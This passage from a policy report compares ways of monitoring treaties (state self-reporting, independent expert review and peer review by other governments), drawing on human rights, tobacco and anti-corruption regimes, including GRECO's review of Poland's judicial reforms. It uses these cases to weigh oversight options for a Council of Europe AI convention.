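The AI convention would start with a much lighter load, since five ratifications produce five first reports, and the Council of Europe has its own budget. The UN's experience is more relevant to the timing of reviews. A government can win an election, replace the judges and rewrite the media law within one term. If its reviews are 14 years apart, three elections may pass before reviewers ask about those changes.

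### Whether reporting reduces torture

Self-reporting might change what governments do even when the process is slow and evasive. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) is the most direct test, and the first systematic study of how a treaty's self-reporting affects human rights outcomes. It covers 154 parties to the torture convention between 1988 and 2014, 53 of which went through three or more cycles of report and review.

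Governments that report differ from those that do not, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Simmons and Creamer therefore weighted their observations. In this kind of method, researchers estimate how likely each country was to report, given its measured characteristics, and give extra weight to countries whose choice was unlikely, such as a repressive government that reported or a democracy that did not.

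An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that reporting has no effect on torture, which is widespread in a quarter of democracies and three quarters of autocracies. Suppose also that 16 of 20 democracies report, but only 4 of 20 autocracies do.

| | Number | With widespread torture | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies that report | 16 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Autocracies that report | 4 | 3 | 5 |
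| Democracies that do not | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Autocracies that do not | 16 | 12 | 1.25 |

Torture is widespread in 7 of the 20 reporting states (35 percent) and 13 of the 20 others (65 percent), which falsely suggests that reporting greatly reduces torture. The last column weights each state by one divided by the chance that a state of its type would report, or not report, as it did. A reporting democracy therefore has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. After weighting, torture is widespread in 50 percent of each group.

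An effect remained in the real data after weighting. Taking part in the process was followed by less pervasive torture and inhumane treatment, measured two years later so that the review came before the change. Simmons and Creamer attribute this to domestic politics, because the process gives people in the country information they can use to press for better compliance. The evidence for this includes shadow reports from civil society, press attention and parliamentary activity.

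Weighting can only correct for differences that researchers have measured, and Simmons and Creamer acknowledge that unobserved differences between governments could still account for some of the result. For example, a new justice minister who wants to improve prison conditions may also insist on sending the overdue report. Because the data don't record the minister's intentions, researchers would credit the review with a reform that would have happened anyway.

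Repeated reviews also take a long time to accumulate. Only about a third of the parties had completed three cycles by 2014. If the first parties to the AI convention report in 2029 and the Conference chooses a four-year interval, their third reports will be due in 2037.

### Joining without complying

Earlier research on treaty membership suggested the opposite. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the practices of 166 countries over several decades in areas that included torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that ratified treaties often had worse records than their other characteristics would predict. Hathaway argued that ratification lets a government gain credit for expressing a commitment. Because nobody monitors the commitment closely, that credit may even reduce pressure for real change.

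Hathaway compared states that had joined with states that had not, while Simmons and Creamer studied what happened among members as they took part in the process. Both results could occur if many members of a treaty do not take part.

Selection may explain much of the remaining conflict. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argue that some rulers sign while intending to break the treaty. The convention exposes rulers who torture to prosecution once they lose power. Those who sign and keep torturing therefore show the opposition that they will do almost anything to stay in office, so the opposition makes less effort. In this model, authoritarian governments that torture heavily are more likely to sign than those that torture less. The model also predicts that rulers who sign stay in office longer and face less opposition,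 and the paper finds support for this in the data.

If they are right, ratification can coincide with more torture without having caused any. Monitoring would also be less effective, because publicity does not deter a ruler who wants the opposition to know about the torture. Their argument probably applies only in part to AI and elections. A government that weakens democracy gradually usually still wants to look democratic, at home and abroad, so it has more reason to hide what it does and more to lose if a report exposes it.

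### Four ways a report could change conduct

In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons set out four mechanisms that could connect reporting with better practice.

Self-reporting can improve compliance in four ways. First, officials who draft reports and defend them before a committee come to accept its standards as normal, or at least learn to argue in its terms. Second, reporting builds knowledge and capacity, since a ministry that has to state how many detainees complained of abuse must start counting them. Third, activists, journalists and members of parliament use the report and the committee's response to press the government. Fourth, committees clarify vague duties as they apply them to one country after another, and judges and lawyers can then cite these interpretations.

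Government reports could help the AI convention in two ways. Many governments do not know which AI systems their own agencies run, and a duty to report could prompt them to make an inventory. If somebody assesses the reports and publishes reasons, case-by-case interpretation could also clarify the terms of Article 5, which have no agreed definition.

Socialisation and mobilisation work least well where the danger is greatest. Socialisation depends on officials having broken the rules through habit or ignorance, but a government that profiles its critics does so on purpose. Mobilisation needs a free press, a working parliament and people who dare to speak, all of which democratic erosion weakens. A country's report might still start a public argument in the early stages of erosion, but a few years later there may be nobody left to respond to it.

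### Reports under the tobacco convention

The WHO's tobacco convention is a useful comparison, because parties report on their policies while others measure cigarette consumption. Every two years, governments fill in a standard questionnaire on policies such as taxes, smoke-free places, health warnings and advertising bans. The convention's secretariat compiles the answers into a global progress report. The common questionnaire makes countries easier to compare than free-form human rights reports do, but governments still supply the answers, which mostly record whether a law exists.

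*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, which Hoffman's team published in the *BMJ* in 2019, looked at consumption instead. The team used figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for more than 95 percent of the world's cigarette consumption, to test whether the decline in smoking sped up after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. World consumption per adult kept falling at about the same rate as before.

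After 2003, annual consumption in high-income and European countries was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult below the forecast from the earlier trend, while in low- and middle-income and Asian countries it was more than 500 above. Tobacco companies may have moved their efforts to poorer markets as richer countries tightened their rules, though the study could not establish this.

The result is limited because almost every country joined, leaving no comparable group of outsiders, and because some governments may have acted during the negotiations, before the date at which the study looks for a break. Smoking in poorer countries might also have risen further without the treaty. Even so, the official reports could not have shown that the global trend had failed to change. Governments reported the laws they had passed, and those reports could be truthful even if cigarette consumption followed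 its earlier trend. A list of AI laws would be even harder to check against results, because the AI convention has no equivalent of cigarette sales.

### Self-reporting on AI so far

Governments already report on AI ethics to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The recommendation is not binding, but it is more explicit than the convention on some points. It states that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

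UNESCO's main tool for following up its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire on a country's laws, institutions, economy, education, research and technical infrastructure. National teams complete it with UNESCO's support, and UNESCO publishes country reports. Chile was the first country to finish an assessment. The assessments are useful for showing what a country lacks, such as a data protection authority with enough staff. They describe the setting in which AI operates but do not test the systems that ministries use. Governments volunteer for the assessment and help carry it out, so it is a form of assisted self-reporting, and nobody uses it to investigate a government that denies wrongdoing.

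Companies report through the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a questionnaire that lets companies describe how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their reports that spring. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese groups such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, but no Chinese developers.

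The questions cover seven areas, from identifying risks and protecting models against theft to labelling AI-generated content. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) summarises the answers. Larger technology companies described more advanced tests, including attempts to make their own models misbehave. Few organisations beyond the largest used watermarks or other technical means to mark AI-generated content. The answers show what companies are prepared to say in public, and rivals, journalists and customers can compare them.

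The OECD does not audit companies' answers to its questionnaire, and companies face no penalty for omitting a failed test or declining to report. The questionnaire is addressed to developers, so it does not cover a ministry that buys a model and uses it against the political opposition. The developer may not know about this use, and the government is not asked to report it.

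## Review by independent experts

A government's report is easier to check when independent experts read it, visit the country and publish their own assessment. The Council of Europe already runs such reviews for another framework convention, the 1995 treaty on national minorities. That treaty's wording is as loose as the AI convention's. Article 14, for instance, only obliges governments to "endeavour to ensure, as far as possible" that people have adequate opportunities for teaching in minority languages where there is sufficient demand. But Article 26 requires the Committee of Ministers to rely on an advisory committee of experts when it judges whether governments have done enough, and the AI convention has no such article.

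### From state report to resolution

The Committee of Ministers appoints the Advisory Committee's 18 independent members, who include lawyers, political scientists, historians and linguists. The Council of Europe's *Monitoring the implementation of the Framework Convention* describes a five-year review cycle that starts when the government sends its report. The Council publishes the report on receipt, so minority organisations can contest it before the experts write anything.

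A few members of the committee then visit the country. They meet officials, members of parliament, ombudspersons, NGOs and minority representatives, and travel beyond the capital to the areas where minorities live. The committee developed this practice itself.

Under a 2019 reform, the committee first approves a draft opinion and sends it to the government in confidence. The government may correct factual errors and ask for clarification, but the committee does not want it to reargue the substance at this stage. The committee then reads the text again, adopts the final opinion and sends it to the government, which has four months to comment, with a possible two-month extension. After that the opinion becomes public even if the government has not replied, so the government can only delay publication.

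The Committee of Ministers closes the cycle with a resolution containing conclusions and recommendations based on the opinion. The Council of Europe has described these resolutions as politically binding, although no court enforces them. The experts also encourage follow-up meetings in the country, where officials and minority organisations discuss how to carry out the recommendations.

### How long a review takes

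Between June 2022 and May 2024 the committee received 21 state reports, made 16 visits and adopted 19 opinions, according to the Council of Europe's *14th activity report* (2024). It was then monitoring 39 states and Kosovo. At that rate it could review all of them in a little over four years, so it can keep to its five-year cycle, whereas the UN committees cannot keep to theirs. Individual reviews vary widely in length.

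| Country | Government's report arrived | Experts visited | Committee adopted its opinion | Months from report to opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liechtenstein | March 2023 | No visit listed | October 2023 | 7 |
| Denmark | March 2023 | June 2023 | February 2024 | 10 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | August 2022 | April 2023 | February 2024 | 17 |
| Azerbaijan | October 2022 | October 2023 | May 2024 | 19 |
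| Slovakia | January 2024 | October 2025 | May 2026 | 28 |
| Croatia | June 2023 | June 2025 | May 2026 | 35 |

Liechtenstein had its resolution by December 2023, but its review was quick partly because the country is small and needed no visit. Most of the delay in the slower reviews came before the visit. The confidential stage took about three months. The committee approved its drafts on Croatia, Slovakia and Ukraine in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *88th plenary meeting of the Advisory Committee*, 2026) and adopted the final texts in May (Council of Europe, *89th plenary meeting of the Advisory Committee*, 2026). The opinion on Ukraine became public on 3 December.

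Slovakia's previous review also took a long time. EUstrat's *Council of Europe criticising Slovakia for violating human rights of national minorities* (2022) explains that the review began with a report in early 2019 and that the pandemic delayed the visit. The resolution came in November 2022, only fourteen months before the next report. Some governments send their reports late, which the committee calls a cause for concern. A late report does not postpone the due date of the next one.

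### Changes that followed the opinions

The committee's activity report mentions governments that now collect better data on minorities, fund strategies against inequality and apply the treaty to more people. In Cyprus, for example, the law protects Armenians, Latins and Maronites as religious groups, and in its latest opinion the committee welcomed a decision to extend the treaty's protection, article by article, to the Cyprus Roma, according to the Council of Europe. h.ua's *Рада Європи дала Україні десять пріоритетних рекомендацій щодо прав національних меншин* (2026) reports that the experts welcomed Ukraine's new laws on national minorities, indigenous peoples and the media.

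The experts observed these changes, but nobody has shown that their opinions caused them. Ukraine, for example, is also a candidate for EU membership, which has its own conditions on minority rights. Other problems have persisted through several cycles. The 2026 opinion on Slovakia still raises the segregation of Roma children in schools (Council of Europe's *Protection of national minorities in Slovakia* (2026)). The committee regretted in its activity report that, 25 years after the treaty took effect, it still had to ask governments to help people who live in cardboard houses without drinking water.

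The committee now uses more urgent language each time a government ignores a recommendation, and since 2023 it has picked ten priorities for each country. Anyone can check whether Ukraine's government has met one of its ten, which is to stop treating minority languages in schools differently according to whether they are official languages of the EU.

### Inspectors who arrive unannounced

The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture has much stronger powers of access. Under the 1987 convention that created it, the committee must notify a government that it intends to visit, but may then go to any place of detention at any time without naming it in advance. Its members can move freely inside and speak to detainees in private. A government may object only in exceptional circumstances, on grounds such as national defence or public safety, and must then immediately discuss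 with the committee how the visit can go ahead. The AI convention, by contrast, does not cover activities with a national security purpose.

The Council of Europe reports that in 2025 the committee made 22 visits to 20 countries and saw 182 places of detention, including 74 prisons and 69 police stations. Eight visits were periodic. The other 14 responded to particular problems, and some were rapid reactions, according to The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions*.

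Governments accept such access partly because the findings are confidential. The committee sends its report to the government and publishes it only when the government asks, so inspectors may learn of a breach that the public never hears about. If a government refuses to cooperate or improve conditions, the committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds majority. Many governments agree to publication. The committee's report on Belgium, published in September 2026, described worsening overcrowding and violence in prisons (Council of Europe's *Deteriorating prison conditions in Belgium risk exposing people to inhuman treatment* (2026)), so neither access nor publicity had been enough to stop the decline.

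GREVIO, the expert group that monitors the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, can act between its regular reviews. If it receives reliable information about a problem that needs immediate attention to prevent serious violations, it may demand a special report from the government. It can then assign members to conduct an urgent inquiry, which may include a visit if the government consents.

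An inspector of AI would need a different kind of access from either body. A visitor can see that a cell is overcrowded, but to find out whether a ministry's software ranks citizens by their politics, an inspector would have to examine the software's data and logs and the instructions staff gave it.

### How many recommendations have an effect

Expert review could also work through its recommendations. Krommendijk (2015), in *The domestic effectiveness of international human rights monitoring in established democracies*, counted how often the recommendations of six UN treaty bodies had an effect in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland from the mid-1990s onwards. He chose these stable democracies, which have capable civil services and active NGOs, because recommendations seemed most likely to work there.

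Krommendijk interviewed 175 officials, politicians, judges, lawyers, academics and NGO staff between 2010 and 2013 and searched government papers, parliamentary records, court judgments and newspapers. He counted a recommendation as effective if it contributed to a change, such as a new law, extra money or a policy study. Signs of a contribution included an explicit reference in a bill, a measure that came soon after the recommendation, and campaigners' use of it. Because he was measuring effectiveness rather than compliance, he did not count cases where a government was already doing what the committee asked.

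One study found that more than 1,000 recommendations led at least partly to 74 measures, a rate of about 6 percent. The rate was 7.4 percent in Finland, 5.9 in New Zealand and 5.4 in the Netherlands. None of the 185 recommendations from the committee on economic, social and cultural rights had any effect.

Most of the ineffective recommendations were too vague. For example, the racial discrimination committee asked the Netherlands to take adequate measures to ensure that ethnic minorities had proper representation in the labour market. Governments answered such requests by listing what they already did. Governments rejected other recommendations outright because of the cost or because they disagreed. New Zealand kept its police tasers, and the Netherlands kept its policy on euthanasia.

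Officials were often scornful of the committees. One Dutch official compared the economic and social rights committee to a "kangaroo court", and others complained that members knew little about the country or repeated NGO criticism without checking it. Officials thought most highly of the Human Rights Committee, yet only four of its 109 recommendations had an effect.

Krommendijk instead attributes the recommendations' effect to people inside the country who took them up. Three days after the children's rights committee criticised New Zealand in 2003 for allowing parents to hit their children, Green MP Sue Bradford announced a bill to repeal the legal defence for doing so. Children's organisations had campaigned on the issue since before 1997, and parliament passed the repeal in 2007. Governments rarely acted without such pressure, and when they did, the change was usually easy and uncontroversial.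 The Netherlands, for example, abolished life sentences for minors, which its courts had never imposed.

The individual cases support this explanation better than the comparison between committees does. Krommendijk points out that 33 of the 74 measures came from the children's rights committee, whose recommendations attracted by far the most campaigning. However, that committee also issued the most recommendations, and its success rate of 8.1 percent was almost the same as the 8.2 percent of the torture committee, which attracted much less campaigning.

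If the explanation holds, the effect of a committee on AI would depend on whether anyone in the country used its findings. All three countries have well-funded children's rights organisations, but few groups have the money and technical skill to press a government about its software.

Krommendijk did find one reason to expect better results from a Council of Europe committee. People in the Netherlands made more use of findings from the Council's torture committee and its commission against racism than of those from the UN bodies, partly because Dutch officials and campaigners regarded the Council's bodies as more legitimate.

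### How participants rate experts and governments

Valentina Carraro's *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019) compares expert review with the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member governments assess each other. Carraro, a political scientist, surveyed the diplomats and committee members who take part in the two procedures and carried out 40 interviews. She asked how well each procedure puts pressure on governments, helps them learn, describes the situation accurately and gives advice they can carry out.

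A large majority of respondents thought that the experts on the treaty bodies gave an accurate picture to a large extent or completely, while only half thought so of the governments' review. One interviewee argued that if the country names were removed from the reviews of Finland and China, readers could still tell from the experts' findings which country respected human rights more, but not from the governments' recommendations. Experts also did slightly better than governments on learning.

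Most respondents thought that review by governments exerted public pressure to a large extent, while just over a third thought so of the treaty bodies. Diplomats find it harder to refuse a recommendation from a country such as Germany or the United States than one from independent experts. One interviewee remarked that governments with little interest in human rights treat the experts' review as an academic exercise and "forget about it the moment you leave the room".

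Carraro measured opinions and does not claim that they match actual compliance. Committee members also had a stake in the answers, since they were rating their own work. Asked whether the treaty bodies give practicable advice, 77 percent of committee members answered "to a large extent" or "completely", compared with 53 percent of diplomats.

Her results suggest a reason to combine the two methods, as the minorities convention does. Experts write the opinion, and governments then adopt a resolution based on it. This adds political weight to the experts' findings without requiring governments to establish the facts, but it also gives governments another opportunity to soften the text.

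### Quick opinions on courts and elections

A five-year cycle is too slow when a government rewrites its election law in a month. The Venice Commission works faster because it assesses individual laws and drafts on request. A country's own government, parliament or head of state can ask for an opinion, and so can the Council of Europe's main bodies and some international organisations, including the EU. A few members study the text, usually talk to the people concerned, and draft an opinion that the full commission adopts at one of its four sessions a year. In urgent cases the commission publishes the opinion first and endorses it at the next session. The Venice Commission's *Greece* (2026), an urgent opinion published in September, covers changes to the rules for registering NGOs and to the criminal liability of their members. The commission also wrote an urgent report on when courts may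 cancel election results, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential vote in 2024.

Lawmakers can enact a law despite an expert warning, as Poland's did in 2020. In December 2019 the lower house of parliament passed a bill that exposed judges to discipline for questioning whether other judges had been properly appointed. The speaker of the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, asked the Venice Commission for an urgent opinion. On 16 January 2020 the commission warned that the bill would further undermine the independence of the courts. The Senate rejected the bill the next day, but the lower house overrode the rejection a week later, and the law took effect in February.

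The opinion arrived in time, but the Polish government ignored it. The EU's Court of Justice later ordered Poland to suspend parts of the law, fined it a million euros a day from October 2021 for not doing so, and ruled in 2023 that the law breached EU law. The AI convention has no court that could follow up an opinion in this way.

The commission can only assess written texts. It could assess a bill that let the police use face recognition at rallies, but it has no way to find out whether they were already doing so in secret.

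### Objections to expert review

Expert review costs money and staff time. Krommendijk cites figures showing that governments sent the UN committees 139 reports totalling 11,294 pages in 2010. The minorities committee shows that a smaller system can be affordable. Its members volunteer their expertise, it met in nine plenary sessions in two years, and it coordinated four of its 16 visits with other Council of Europe bodies. With five parties and a five-year cycle, a committee under the AI convention would write about one opinion a year.

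Critics also question the quality of the experts. Governments nominate them, and the Parliamentary Assembly has called for the torture committee's members to be selected more fairly and transparently. Krommendijk concedes that some complaints were justified, but found that officials used the committees' weaknesses as an excuse to dismiss advice they disliked. In the minorities review, a government can correct errors during a confidential stage before publication, so it has less excuse to dismiss the advice. Lawyers alone could not assess AI systems, so a committee on AI would also need engineers, whom companies can pay far more.

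Most seriously, governments ignore much of what experts recommend. OpenGlobalRights' *Following up* proposes that development programmes already under way in a country help carry out the recommendations of several UN bodies together. Publicity may matter as much. FUEN, a federation of European minority organisations, asked PACE in 2026 to draw more attention to the results of the minorities review, which suggests that few politicians read them.

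Follow-up depends on the government's cooperation, and a government can also withdraw from the treaty. After the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, the Advisory Committee could not complete its review there, and Russia's withdrawal from the minorities convention took effect in August 2024. The torture committee lost its right to visit Russian prisons when Russia's withdrawal from the torture convention took effect on 1 November 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

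## Review by other governments

In a peer review, officials of other member governments assess a country, and every government that judges others must accept their judgment in turn. Carraro's survey suggested that governments find other governments harder to ignore than independent experts.

The Council of Europe uses this method against corruption through the Group of States against Corruption (GRECO). Seventeen states founded GRECO in 1999. It now has 48 members, according to Politis' *GRECO's 2025 Report Cites Cyprus Reforms as Examples of Good Practice*. Like the AI convention, it is open to states outside the Council of Europe, and its members include the United States and Kazakhstan.

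### How GRECO reviews a country

GRECO evaluates every member in each round, and each round has its own theme. The fourth round, launched in 2012, deals with members of parliament, judges and prosecutors. The fifth, from 2017, covers ministers, other top officials and the police, and the sixth, from 2025, covers local and regional government.

A review starts with a questionnaire, which the government must answer at least three months before the reviewers arrive. GRECO picks a team of three or four reviewers from lists on which each government names up to five experts, who may include its own representatives in GRECO. Under the rules of procedure published by the Council of Europe, the visit normally lasts no more than five days. The host government proposes the programme, subject to the team's agreement. The reviewers meet officials and people from civil society but, unlike the torture committee,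 have no right to go anywhere unannounced.

The team members send in their written contributions within 14 days of the visit, and GRECO's secretariat turns them into a draft report, on which the government has at least 21 days to comment. All members then receive the text at least two weeks before one of GRECO's three plenary meetings a year, which should take place within six months of the visit. The government under review can argue its case there, but the plenary can amend and adopt the report without its agreement, as GRECO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Publication, however, requires the government's consent, which every government has given so far, sometimes after a few months.

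The government then has 18 months to report on what it has done. Officials from two other member states compare its answers with the recommendations and propose grading each one as implemented satisfactorily, partly implemented, or not implemented. The plenary adopts the grades. If recommendations remain open, the government gets another 18 months. Since the fifth round, GRECO has normally closed the procedure once a country has fully implemented two thirds of its recommendations.

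GRECO has up to six months to examine each of the two reports. Even if a government meets every deadline, four years can therefore pass between the original findings and GRECO's decision that the government has done too little. GRECO then asks for further reports, writes to senior officials and finally sends a high-level delegation, but it cannot impose sanctions.

### What the implementation rates measure

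By the end of 2025 GRECO had published follow-up reports on 32 states in the fifth round. According to the Council of Europe, these states had fully or partly implemented 69.6 percent of the recommendations on central government and 77.2 percent of those on law enforcement. A year earlier the figures were 63 and 71.7 percent, but they covered only 26 states, so the change in the group may explain some of the rise. The rate is almost 90 percent in the fourth round, which has had longer to run. In that round, 15.5 percent of the recommendations about members of parliament remain unimplemented, compared with 8.6 percent for judges and 5.7 percent for prosecutors.

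These rates include partly implemented recommendations as well as fully implemented ones. In November 2024 GRECO graded Poland on 22 recommendations from the fourth round and a special review of its courts. Poland had fully implemented eight, partly implemented nine and not implemented five, a result GRECO called "globally unsatisfactory". Poland's rate would be 77 percent by the annual report's method, but 36 percent if only full implementation counted.

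The rates are also a poor measure of how corrupt a country is. Denmark regularly ranks near the top of international rankings for clean government, yet six years after its fifth-round evaluation it had satisfied GRECO on only two of 14 recommendations, according to eucrim's *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports*. Finland, which has a similar reputation, had implemented 11 of 14 by February 2026, and GRECO closed its procedure, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe's anti-corruption group welcomes Finland's progress*. The difference probably depends more on whether each government wanted new rules for its ministers than on how many ministers take bribes.

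### Poland's judicial reforms

Poland's case shows that peer review can respond when a government changes its institutions between reviews. GRECO made five recommendations about Polish judges in 2012, and by March 2017 it considered all but one fully implemented. But the government had announced an overhaul of the courts that January. If GRECO had followed its ordinary procedure, it would have kept asking how Poland checked judges' asset declarations while parliament changed who appointed the judges.

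In December 2017 GRECO instead used Rule 34 of its procedure for the first time (Council of Europe, 2018). This rule allows an ad hoc review in exceptional circumstances, for example when reliable information suggests that new laws may seriously violate anti-corruption standards. GRECO made the decision at a meeting that ended on 8 December, the day the Sejm, Poland's lower house of parliament, passed the two laws that worried GRECO most. The president signed them on 20 December.

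A Czech and a British official compared two Polish laws with European standards. GRECO's plenary adopted their findings on 23 March 2018 as the *Ad hoc Report on Poland (Rule 34)*. One law was already in force, and the other took effect ten days later.

The first law concerned the National Council of the Judiciary, which selects candidates for judgeships. Fifteen of its 25 members are judges, and other judges used to elect them. The law gave that power to the Sejm and ended the sitting judge members' terms early, with no apparent way for them to challenge their removal. Parliament already filled six other seats, so it now chose 21 of the 25 members. GRECO's standard is that judges should elect at least half the members of such a council.

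The second law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for those already in office, and let the president decide which of them could stay on. GRECO objected to the combination of a lower retirement age and extensions, though not to either in itself, because together they made judges who wanted to keep their posts dependent on the president. It described the arrangement as, in effect, a "re-appointment system". Almost 40 percent of the court's judges stood to lose their posts on 3 July 2018. The president could also appoint a special commissioner to open disciplinary cases against Supreme Court judges or take over existing ones.

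The Polish authorities defended the changes, and the two officials could check much of that defence against the legal texts. The government argued that the constitution, as the Constitutional Tribunal had interpreted it, required the council's judges to serve a common term. GRECO replied that the Tribunal's judgment did not require dismissing every sitting member at once. The government called the president's wider choice in appointing the head of the Supreme Court a one-time measure, but GRECO found no time limit in the law. The government also pointed out that several European countries have no judicial council, or have one that does not meet GRECO's standard. GRECO did not accept either point as an excuse, because the council is so central to appointing judges in Poland.

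Two reviewers then visited Poland on 15 and 16 May. They met officials from the president's and prime minister's offices, judges, prosecutors, the ombudsman's office, a human rights organisation and journalists. GRECO's *Addendum to the Fourth Round Evaluation Report on Poland (Rule 34)* (2018), adopted on 22 June, replaced the four preliminary recommendations with six. It concluded that the laws, taken together and on top of earlier changes, including a merger of the offices of justice minister and chief prosecutor, had significantly weakened the independence of the courts. Assessing the laws together is important because a government that erodes democracy by statute can usually find a foreign precedent for each law on its own.

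The Polish government had published its laws, and the Venice Commission, the European Commission and a UN rapporteur had already criticised them, so GRECO did not uncover a hidden breach. Its peer review added a follow-up procedure and an assessment that government delegations, including Poland's, had debated and adopted.

### What Poland did about the recommendations

GRECO assessed this again in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024. The table gives the first and last of these assessments, from GRECO's *Second Addendum to the Second Compliance Report* (2019) and *Third Interim Compliance Report* (2025).

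| Recommendation of June 2018 | December 2019 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Let judges elect at least half of the judicial council | Not implemented | Partly |
| Reconsider two new Supreme Court chambers and reduce the executive's role in running the court | Partly | Partly |
| Do not force sitting Supreme Court judges out early and let the executive choose who stays | Implemented | Implemented |
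| Keep the executive out of disciplinary cases against Supreme Court judges | Not implemented | Partly |
| Keep the executive out of appointing and dismissing heads of ordinary courts | Not implemented | Not implemented |
| Keep the executive out of disciplinary cases against ordinary judges | Not implemented | Partly |

Poland fully met one recommendation, on judges' retirement, which GRECO had called its most pressing concern. Parliament repealed the retirement rules in November 2018, and the judges returned to their posts. But GRECO itself linked the repeal to a case that the European Commission had brought before the EU's Court of Justice. The court ordered Poland in October 2018 to suspend the rules while it considered the case, and ruled in June 2019 that they breached EU law. GRECO's recommendation may have contributed to the repeal, but the court's order was binding.

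On four of the other five recommendations, the Polish authorities either reported nothing new in 2019 or described measures that GRECO thought did not address the recommendation. On the fifth, concerning the new chambers, the justice ministry analysed the chambers' judgments and concluded that the chambers worked well, and GRECO graded the recommendation "partly implemented". In 2023 the government denied that GRECO could legitimately examine the reforms, according to Agence Europe's *According to two Council of Europe reports, Poland's progress*.

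The government that took office in December 2023 accepted the criticism and promised to implement all the recommendations. In July 2024 the Sejm passed a law under which judges would again elect the 15 judge members of the council, as GRECO had asked. The president sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. GRECO raised the grade to "partly implemented" because of the law, although it was not in force.

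The rules were still unchanged at the end of 2025, according to Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties groups. On 15 May 2026 the Sejm again elected the council's 15 judges, including 13 proposed by the governing coalition's parties (Rzeczpospolita, *143 uchwały w 100 dni*, 2026). At the start of December the president vetoed a bill meant to settle the status of judges appointed under the disputed system (Notes From Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights had put similar cases on hold to give Poland time to change its laws, but in November it resumed work on about 1,600 of them (European Court of Human Rights, *End of adjournment in Polish “rule-of-law” cases*, 2026).

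GRECO first called Poland's compliance "globally unsatisfactory" in December 2019, but it did not use its strongest measure, sending a high-level delegation to Warsaw, until 28 November 2025. By then the government already agreed with most of what the delegation had to say. The Council of Europe's *Poland* lists ministers, parliamentarians, prosecutors and the head of the anti-corruption bureau among those the delegation met, but nobody from the president's office, where the law on the judicial council had stalled.

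### Laws are easier to review than conduct

Visiting officials can establish only so much, as GRECO's review of the new disciplinary rules for judges shows. By 2019 GRECO had heard allegations that disciplinary officers were pursuing judges for their rulings, for referring questions to the EU's Court of Justice, for criticising the reforms, or merely for attending events where others criticised the reforms. GRECO wrote that it could not assess each allegation. It could say that the law made such abuse possible, and that this possibility alone would make judges more cautious.

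That restraint follows from GRECO's mandate, which gives it no power to receive or investigate individual cases. Its reviewers can compare a statute with a standard, question the officials who apply the statute and listen to the people it affects, but they can't open a disciplinary officer's files to learn why a case began.

Under the AI convention, reviewers from other governments could notice a law that put the AI regulator under the interior minister, or one that let the police use face recognition at rallies without a warrant. They could also notice a set of changes that were defensible individually but not together. If the interior ministry used face recognition without any law authorizing it, the reviewers would need somebody to tell them, and even then they might be able to report only that the allegation had been made.

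### Reviews of bribery laws and of human rights

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its parties to make it a crime for companies to bribe foreign officials. The parties review one another's laws and enforcement in successive phases through the Working Group on Bribery, which is made up of their officials. This is a closer match than GRECO for one of the AI convention's problems, because the treaty binds governments but targets the conduct of companies.

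In a two-year follow-up on Poland, the Working Group reported that holding a company liable remained "virtually impossible", because Polish law required a person to be convicted first. Poland had no national strategy against foreign bribery and had sent its report late. The Working Group also criticised the executive's influence over the appointment, discipline and removal of prosecutors, a weakness that GRECO had also found. This influence matters to a treaty on foreign bribery because prosecutors who answer to a minister might not pursue a company that the minister favours.

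Enforcement is difficult to judge from outside, however. If a country has never prosecuted a company for foreign bribery, its companies may not be paying bribes or its prosecutors may not be pursuing them, and reviewers cannot tell which from the number of cases. Reviewers of the AI convention would have a similar difficulty with a country whose regulator had never found a harmful system.

The Universal Periodic Review covers the human rights record of every UN member state. Governments question the state under review and make recommendations, and other organisations can submit information beforehand. For Poland's 2022 review, the Council of Europe (2022) submitted the findings of its human rights commissioner, who had concluded that the country's judicial reform affected the independence of every main part of the justice system.

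The UN review differs from GRECO's procedure in two ways that matter for a treaty on AI. A state under the UN review chooses which recommendations to accept, whereas GRECO's rules require members to implement all of theirs. A high acceptance rate at the UN may therefore mean only that the recommendations were mild. Governments at the UN also make their recommendations individually, so a government that criticises an ally risks damaging relations on its own. In GRECO the whole plenary adopts the text, which spreads that risk. As a result, GRECO's reports on Poland are fairly blunt, or at least blunter than one would expect from diplomats writing about a fellow EU member.

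### Reviews that cost money

Some peer reviews can hurt a country financially. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews countries in much the same way as GRECO but also publishes two lists. Countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses go on what journalists call the grey list, and the FATF monitors them more closely. It calls on governments to require extra checks on transactions involving countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

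Banks consult the lists when assessing a customer's risk, so a listing can slow payments and make credit more expensive even if no government imposes a formal sanction. This works because regulators can fine banks for handling dirty money, which gives them their own reason to react.

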